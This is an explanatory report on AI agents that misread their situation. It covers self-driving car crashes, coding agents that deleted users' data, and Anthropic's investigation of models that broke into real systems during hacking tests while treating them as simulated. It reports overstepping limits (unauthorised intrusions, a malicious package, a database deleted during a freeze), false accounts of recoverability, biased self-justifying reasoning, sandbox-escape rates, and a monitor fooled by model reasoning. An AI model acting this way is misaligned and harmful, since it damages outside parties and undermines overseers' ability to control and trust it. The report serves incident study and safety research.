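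Permissions also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. An email assistant needs to be able to mark messages as read, so a list of allowed tools would not have protected the user who missed the deadline. The harness would have to track that the instruction came from a marketing email and prevent that email from affecting how other messages are handled.

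## Accident and incident reports

Researchers who test a system with misleading inputs know from the start which input is false, but accident investigators have to work backwards from the damage. They try to establish what was there, what the system registered, what it inferred, what it did, and what would have corrected the error. How far they get depends largely on the records. A self-driving test car logs its software's output several times a second, while someone who loses files to a coding agent may have only a chat log, including what the agent said afterwards about its mistake.

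### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The most thorough account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators had the driving software's log, video from inside the car and the phone records of the operator, whose job was to supervise the car from the driver's seat.

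The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car's sensors reported no faults. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software kept tracking her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
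| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the new label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. When the label changed again, the process restarted.

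Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing towards the car's lane, but the software discarded them, so it acted much like an agent that reacts only to its latest observation. The car's sensors had worked, and the misreading came from how the software interpreted their data.

The design also did not account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. The software assigned pedestrians no explicit goal there, although it could predict a crossing from someone's measured movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because the design did not allow for jaywalking. Pedestrians were uncommon on that stretch of road, but the city counted 66 in one day in June 2018. A nearby event had probably raised the number. The median had brickwork that looked like a path, along with signs telling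 people to use the crosswalk.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. By 1.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg had moved too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software detected an emergency.

The software then delayed its response to the emergency for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

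After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision without exceeding Uber's limits on braking. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car could have stopped in time if the system had predicted Herzberg's path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 49 metres from the point of collision and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained. If the car had immediately braked at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been travelling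 at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped much less than predicting her path correctly.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. The NTSB still concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully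 replacing it.

### The human supervisor

Uber relied on the operator to catch such mistakes. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

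The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system. But the tablet had recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Without the logs, investigators might have blamed a distracting tablet. The car's video could also have misled them, because Herzberg became visible in it only about two seconds before impact. When investigators visited the road at the same time of night, they could see considerably farther than the video suggested.

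The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had done too little to prevent *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber rarely reviewed its cabin videos to check whether operators were paying attention. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

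The operator can reasonably be named as the probable cause, but the software also failed. Its prediction would still have been wrong if the operator had looked up in time to compensate. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. Fortune reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash when they made the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unexpected situation.

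### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned. One was a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The other, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, examined what Cruise had told regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and was more critical of the car's design.

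The Cruise car had set off from a green light next to a human-driven Nissan. On the far side of the junction, the pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, carried her briefly on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the next lane.

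Up to that first collision, the Cruise car had classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. Koopman notes that about 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for the two were already consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path, not whether the Nissan might hit the woman or where she might land.

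The car's tracking of the woman became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. The car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact, because it had detected something in the road ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. At that point she had just landed in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then more than a second to stop, so a human driver would have been too slow. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the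 car would have had to start braking.

Koopman argues that the car had reason to be careful even earlier, because a person was standing in a traffic lane, unable to move on, with a car approaching her. The Cruise car had also accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left less margin if anything went wrong. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down near pedestrians in a crosswalk.

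### Mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision

After hitting the woman, the car braked to a halt. It then had to either stay there or move out of traffic, and it chose based on two misreadings of its situation.

The software's first mistake was about where the car had hit the woman. It located impacts using the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's own body hid most of her from the relevant lidar sensors, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane.

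The software's second error was about the car's position. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software determined that the car still had to move. The car set off again 1.83 seconds after the impact, after stopping for less than a tenth of a second, and reached 7.7 mph with the woman beneath it.

When Cruise's software responded to a collision, it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. According to Exponent, its trouble classifying the woman therefore did not affect its decision to pull over. More stable labels could have improved Uber's system, but they would not have kept the Cruise car from pulling over. The Cruise car needed a better estimate of where the woman was, or a rule to stay stopped after hitting someone it could no longer locate.

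The car's sensors continued to pick up evidence that it had misread the situation. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, a front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. At 5.8 seconds, the difference in rotation between the wheels put the car into a fault mode, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. The fault mode prevented greater harm, since the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. But the software had stopped the car for a mechanical problem and still had not recognised that a person was underneath.

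Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before it moved. Waiting a few seconds does little harm in almost any other situation, whereas moving a car with someone trapped beneath it may do irreversible harm. Exponent adds that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

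Cruise also gave an incomplete account in the hours after the crash. Just after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The longest video they had then lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car moved again. A longer video became available at 2:14 a.m., but no one received a notification until 6:28 a.m. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and had told colleagues. Cruise later played or tried to play the full video for regulators but did not point out the dragging. California then suspended its permit for driverless operation.

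The published reports establish the sequence of events well but do not explain why Cruise built the car this way. Exponent worked from data and documents that Cruise supplied, did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software, and was not asked to assess the company's wider safety practices. Redactions in its report also hide much of how the software detects collisions and chooses a response.

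### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

The best-known software cases are much less certain. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity company, was experimenting with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In his account, which Slashdot quotes from a Mashable article, he called himself a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. He asked the agent to move the files from some earlier coding experiments into a new folder.

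According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. The moves then reportedly overwrote all but one of the files, according to the database's *Gemini CLI* page.

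A move can destroy files because, on Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Suppose an agent moves "notes.txt" to "project", but there is no such folder. The file is renamed "project". When the agent moves a second file there, that file is also renamed "project" and replaces the first. Each later move may report success even though it overwrites the previous file. Only the last file the agent moved remains, under the name "project".

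The evidence that the agent misread its situation is fairly good, since its later commands make sense only if the folder existed. It is less clear whether the agent misinterpreted an error message or never received one. The agent said that the command had "likely failed silently" and that it had mistaken the later moves for successes. But it wrote this after Gupta could not find his files, and "likely" suggests that it was guessing from the record of its commands, as any other reader would have to. Its confession of "gross incompetence" adds no evidence about the cause.

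Gupta published more than most users who lose files. The AI Incident Database's Japanese entry, *インシデント 1178*, links to his report and to a "purported" record of the full conversation. That word is appropriate because the log comes from the user who lost the files.

The agent could have prevented the loss by listing the new folder before moving anything, moving one file and checking where it went, or using a form of the command that does not overwrite files. Each precaution would have taken a few seconds at most. Unlike a car approaching a pedestrian, the agent was under no time pressure, so the theory of acting on incomplete information favours checking.

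### Replit and the change freeze

In the same month, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using a coding agent from the company Replit to build an app. He reported that the agent had deleted his company's production database, which held its live data. It did so during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Lemkin also said that the agent had told him the data could not be recovered, which turned out to be false.

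Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and said that such a deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible. The apology is good evidence that the deletion happened, since a company has little reason to admit to a loss its product did not cause. It does not explain why the agent acted, and much of the public account of that rests on Lemkin's posts and on what the agent told him. The AI Incident Database entry is similarly cautious, stating only that the agent "reportedly" ran the destructive commands.

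The deletion could have been a misreading or a bad choice. The agent may not have understood that the freeze covered the database, or may no longer have had the instruction in its context window, as can happen after compaction. It may also have had the instruction in context and gone ahead anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the exact text the model received just before the deletion. An explanation the agent wrote afterwards can't show which happened, because a model asked why it broke a rule can produce a plausible answer whether or not the rule affected its decision.

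The false statement about recovery could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. An agent needs documentation, a tool or an actual restore attempt to know whether a backup exists and can be restored. A user in this position should test the backup instead of relying on the agent, particularly when the agent has just been wrong about the same system.

A freeze that exists only as an instruction also depends on the agent remembering and obeying it. If the agent had only had access to a test copy of the database, it could not have deleted the live data, whether through a misreading or a bad choice. Such a limit is the software equivalent of the bottom layer in Brooks's robot, which avoids obstacles.

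### Deleting the wrong folder in 2026

Gupta's agent was wrong about whether a folder existed. In more recent reports from users of Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent, the agent seems to have identified the right folder but sent a command that deleted far more than that folder.

In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking Cursor's agent to move a project folder to another drive. The user had let the agent run commands without approval. After moving the folder, the agent decided to delete the now-empty original, using a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. By the user's account, an error in the quotation marks around the folder's name changed the target to the whole C: drive, and the command deleted about 200 gigabytes, including most of the user's installed programs.

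A similar complaint, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, concerns a version of Cursor from June 2026. According to a reply, the scenario is familiar and occurs because the agent's command passes through two Windows command-line programs, PowerShell and cmd.exe, which handle quotation marks differently. In some cases, the folder's path shrinks to the root of the drive before the deletion starts. The command also bypasses the Recycle Bin, so the user can't restore the files from there.

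The two reports support each other on the mechanism, but nobody appears to have verified the details independently. The first user writes that free space on the drive fell from about 400 to about 200 gigabytes, but deleting files should increase free space, so the user may have meant used space. The discrepancy doesn't cast much doubt on the loss itself, but an official investigation would have resolved it.

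The agent could have avoided the loss by using a weaker command. The old folder was supposed to be empty, and Windows has a form of the same command that deletes only empty folders. If the path had been shortened to the root of the drive, that form would have failed without deleting anything. Using it would have tested the agent's belief that it was deleting an empty folder. The harness could also have blocked any command to delete an entire drive, provided that it checked the path after both programs had processed the quotation marks.

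In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, deleted about 240 gigabytes of downloads and other files. The user had asked it to move some source code from C: to D:, and had earlier redirected several personal folders from one drive to the other. Redirected folders can confuse an agent because a path that appears to lead to one place actually leads to another. Codex may have misread its environment in this way, but a badly written command could have caused the same loss, and the report does not establish the cause.

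### Comparing the cases

The table sorts five of these cases by the points at which an agent's loop can fail.

| Case | Observation | Interpretation | User's intent | Effect of the action | Check of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Sensors detected Herzberg in time | Did not recognise that she was crossing | Not at issue | Braking came too late by design | Operator was not watching |
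| Cruise | Car's body hid most of the woman | Took a frontal impact for a side impact | Not at issue | Pulling over dragged her | Wheel data stopped the car after several seconds |
| Gemini CLI | Unclear whether an error reached the agent | Took a missing folder for an existing one | Apparently understood | Moves overwrote files | Agent did not check that the folder existed |
| Replit | Unknown | Unknown | Agent broke the freeze, for unknown reasons | Deleted live data | Agent was wrong about recovery |
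| Cursor, C: drive | No known fault | No known fault | User had not asked for a deletion | Command hit the whole drive | Nothing checked the final path |

A working check could have changed the outcome in each case. The Gemini agent could have checked that the folder existed, and Uber's operator could have been watching the road. Some studies of failed agent runs record only the first error. An investigator who did the same here would attribute the Uber crash to an error of interpretation and the Cursor loss to a malformed command, and would miss that every case also lacked a working check.

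To be useful, however, a check has to come before the damage. The Cruise car detected that something was wrong, but only after it had dragged the woman for several seconds. On the C: drive, even a perfect check after the deletion would only have revealed the loss. Before an irreversible action, the agent or its harness has to test the belief behind it, for example by confirming that a folder is empty before deleting it.

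Neither car crash depended on what a passenger wanted, so the column for the user's intent is nearly empty for the cars. Software agents receive more varied requests and more rules about how to carry them out. The Cursor user had asked for a move, which could reasonably include removing the empty folder left behind. Many people would still prefer the agent to ask first. If the deletion had worked as intended, the user might not have objected or even noticed.

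### Missing totals and uneven investigations

These cases don't show how often agents misread their situation, because nobody counted the comparable occasions when they read it correctly. Cruise said this was the first time one of its driverless cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur independently, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. That range is also for injuries rather than misreadings, which can be harmless. The Cruise car's false belief about the lane edge, for example, would have caused no harm on most trips.

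Uber's crash records have the same problem. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The totals don't show whether the other drivers weren't paying attention or the test cars braked for obstacles that weren't there, the kind of false alarm that led Uber to delay emergency braking.

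Severe cases also attract far more attention than minor ones. People rarely post about an agent that created a folder in the wrong place and then corrected itself, so a collection of published losses will make agents look worse at noticing their errors than they are. It may also make deletion look like the typical result of a misreading, when a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may be much more common but harder to notice.

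The investigations vary in quality as much as the incidents vary in severity. The NTSB's investigators were independent, had the car's logs and could check the operator's statements against other records. Exponent also had detailed logs, but it worked for the company it was investigating. The evidence in the software cases is mainly what users posted and what the agents told them, and the Codex case rests on a single user's account. A count of causes should therefore not give all the cases equal weight.

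An accident investigation can examine only one sequence of events. The NTSB could establish that the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, because the log and the design documents both show this. But it could not rerun the evening with only that fault corrected, so any claim that she would have survived depends on a simulation or a calculation.

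## Models that attacked real systems they called simulated

Investigators can approximately rerun an incident involving a language model, because a transcript records most of what the model received and they can restart the model from any point in it. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. In their reasoning, the models had treated those systems as simulated or as part of the exercise. The reruns help to establish whether the models believed this and whether the belief affected what they did.

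### Four intrusions

Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model tries to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text called the flag. These tests measure how well a model can hack, so Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that block attacks in its released products. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

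According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and added a fourth.

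| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took over an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and copied user records | In the most closely studied run, the company's system stopped responding |
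| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software repository | Published a malicious package there, then used one security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system nearby | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to open an account with the repository, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Its package stayed online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them.

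The first review found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of these incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 case. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Neither total measures how often a model attacks a real system when it can reach one and cannot finish its task, because probably few of those runs met both conditions.

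### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of *alignment*, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had read in their prompts that there was no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. A realistic target was not clear evidence against this, since such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognising that its target was real.

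Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, put more of the blame on the models. The September assessment then named two faults. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model misreads its situation because it interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a kind of bad choice in which the model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

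Anthropic also withdrew its confidence about what the models had believed, because in July it had relied solely on their own statements. The July account already contained a reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the (genuine) security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks correctly showed the year as 2026.

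### How to test what a model believed

The most direct method is to read the model's chain of thought alongside its actions, but this misled Anthropic in July because models don't write down everything that influences them.

Researchers can also cut a transcript off partway through, insert a question such as "Are you connected to the real internet?", and sample the model's answer. The wording of the question affects the answer. Mythos 5 often answered an open question like "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one.

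*Resampling* means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with the evidence edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. This doesn't rely on the model's own explanation of its behaviour. But the edits may look unnatural, and longer replays need another model to generate the tool results. The replayed model also starts with everything it had already done in the recorded run, so it might continue an attack it would never have started.

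Finally, researchers can examine the network's internal values. Anthropic used *natural language autoencoders*, which turn those values into a descriptive paragraph, and a *template lens*, which measures how closely the values resemble those that usually come before a given word. The autoencoders' descriptions can contain made-up details, and the lens scores only one word at a time.

Language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. It places the most trust in the chain of thought and the answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The July error makes that trust a little harder to justify, and the replays seem to be better evidence of what caused the models' actions.

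### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the run, the model had labelled only about 1% as real and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies were asked a direct question and had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access. An agent that had read it should need more evidence before concluding that a system was real. But Mythos 5 received a lot of evidence over nearly 1,900 actions, and it often counted signs of reality as signs of a good simulation. For instance, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It interpreted later evidence to fit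 its first conclusion, like the agent in the earlier calculation that discounted every clue.

Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to inserted questions acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the first compaction, around action 870. It was still near zero when the model published the package, but rose to about 40% after the second compaction. Anthropic notes the changes after each compaction but doesn't explain them. The first summary may have recorded as fact that the run was a simulation and left out the earlier doubts, while the second may have dropped some of the argument for that belief.

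The answers also depended on how the researchers asked, which had no bearing on whether the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary questions, but 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

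In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence about the target. Even the 5% estimate did not justify the attack, because at those odds going ahead makes sense only if the harm of attacking a real system is less than 19 times the benefit of finding the flag in a test, and that benefit is very small.

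### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

To test whether Mythos 5's belief affected its actions, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real repository or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

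This suggests that the model's belief made no difference, but the measure is imprecise. A model could start writing that the target *might* be real after raising its estimate only from 1% to 10%. When the researchers asked about real-world impact at the end of such replays, the extra signs raised acknowledgements only from 10% to 17%, a difference within the margin of error. The signs may therefore have changed the model's words more than its belief. In that case, its behaviour looks more like a willingness to run a 10% risk of attacking a stranger than indifference to whether the target was real.

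Stating outright that the system was real had a much stronger effect. When a line in the tool output said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model did treat real and simulated systems differently, but only when the evidence was explicit.

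The researchers also inserted a user message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. Without this reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last item in its context window, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

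In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The reminder experiment makes this less certain, because the models would have had to keep following one instruction for hundreds of turns. A limit set at the start might work better than one added halfway through an attack, since the model would not have to abandon something it had already begun.

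Evidence from inside the network is weak. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable sentences. In 4% of the model's reassuring answers, the autoencoder produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so these descriptions may simply summarise the text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

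### The research model and the missing exit

After its target went offline, the research model used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of it. The evidence was more mixed than in Mythos 5's case. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast.

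The model still leaned towards the answer that let it continue. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be a sign of the real internet, while the model had labelled only 31% that way during the run. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Asked a follow-up question later, it agreed in every answer that it had been somewhat biased. But in the example Anthropic gives, the question describes the bias and asks the model whether it agrees, and a model inclined to agree with its user might have said yes whether or not it was biased.

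The replays also undermine the encouraging part of the July account, that the research model recognised a real company and stopped. When replayed from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every group of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

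The model stopped every time the researchers began its reasoning at that point with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. So the false belief seems to have mattered a good deal for this model, but correcting it did not end the search for a target. In replays where the researchers gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real systems, then always began looking for simulated ones.

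The exercise had given the model no way to give up. In another set of replays, the researchers added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised that using it would carry no penalty. The model always used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was offline. When the replays started from a later point, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

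The behaviour of the early version of Opus 4.6 supports the same explanation. It recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into the outside party's machine. It never called its environment simulated, but it treated the attack as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never questioned in any of them whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others.

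### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but misjudged whether it had permission to attack it. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and when asked whether the company was a real business, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the website from the test network and the names matched.

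The researchers asked the model to divide its belief among three explanations. On average, it put 47% on the target being a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% on a system built for the exercise and 25% on an unrelated company. These estimates are not unreasonable, but with a one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company, the model should have checked. In replays of key moments, it questioned who owned the target or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

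Replays confirmed that telling Opus 4.7 it lacked permission affected its behavior more than giving it evidence that the business was real. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions involved reading rather than changing or probing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

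When asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes in 75% of samples. But when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it did not. The harness might therefore have prevented the attack by asking a more specific question like this before the model first contacted a new system, though Anthropic did not report testing this in a full run.

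### Limits instead of claims

In August, Anthropic asked outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". A model that reads the claim and then finds a working connection has to decide whether the claim is false or the internet is fake, while the instruction applies in either case. Anthropic also asked testers to name the permitted targets, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and check before every test that the environment is sealed.

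Removing the false claim would not prevent every such incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. The model may still have misread what it had permission to do, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately.

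### How newer models behave

To test more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, a model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the systems it was permitted to use. In another, a model doing ordinary software work could not finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
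|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the capture-the-flag task, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The sandbox test shows a clearer improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate.

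In every harmful capture-the-flag run, the model had written that part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. This time the models were right, since Anthropic had built the environment and other language models had written the human messages. The models may therefore have taken some of the harmful actions because they correctly recognised an unconvincing test. The test software was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a neutral environment.

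Replaying the original transcripts with other models avoids the problem of an unconvincing simulation, but it makes each model continue an attack that another model began. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay that started after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, while Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% and Mythos 5 itself in 23%. But Opus 5 almost never stopped when the replay started after the research model had begun attacking neighbouring systems. Each replay covered only the next turn.

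### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

A false belief written into a transcript can also mislead software that checks the transcript. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, based on Opus 4.8, over the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

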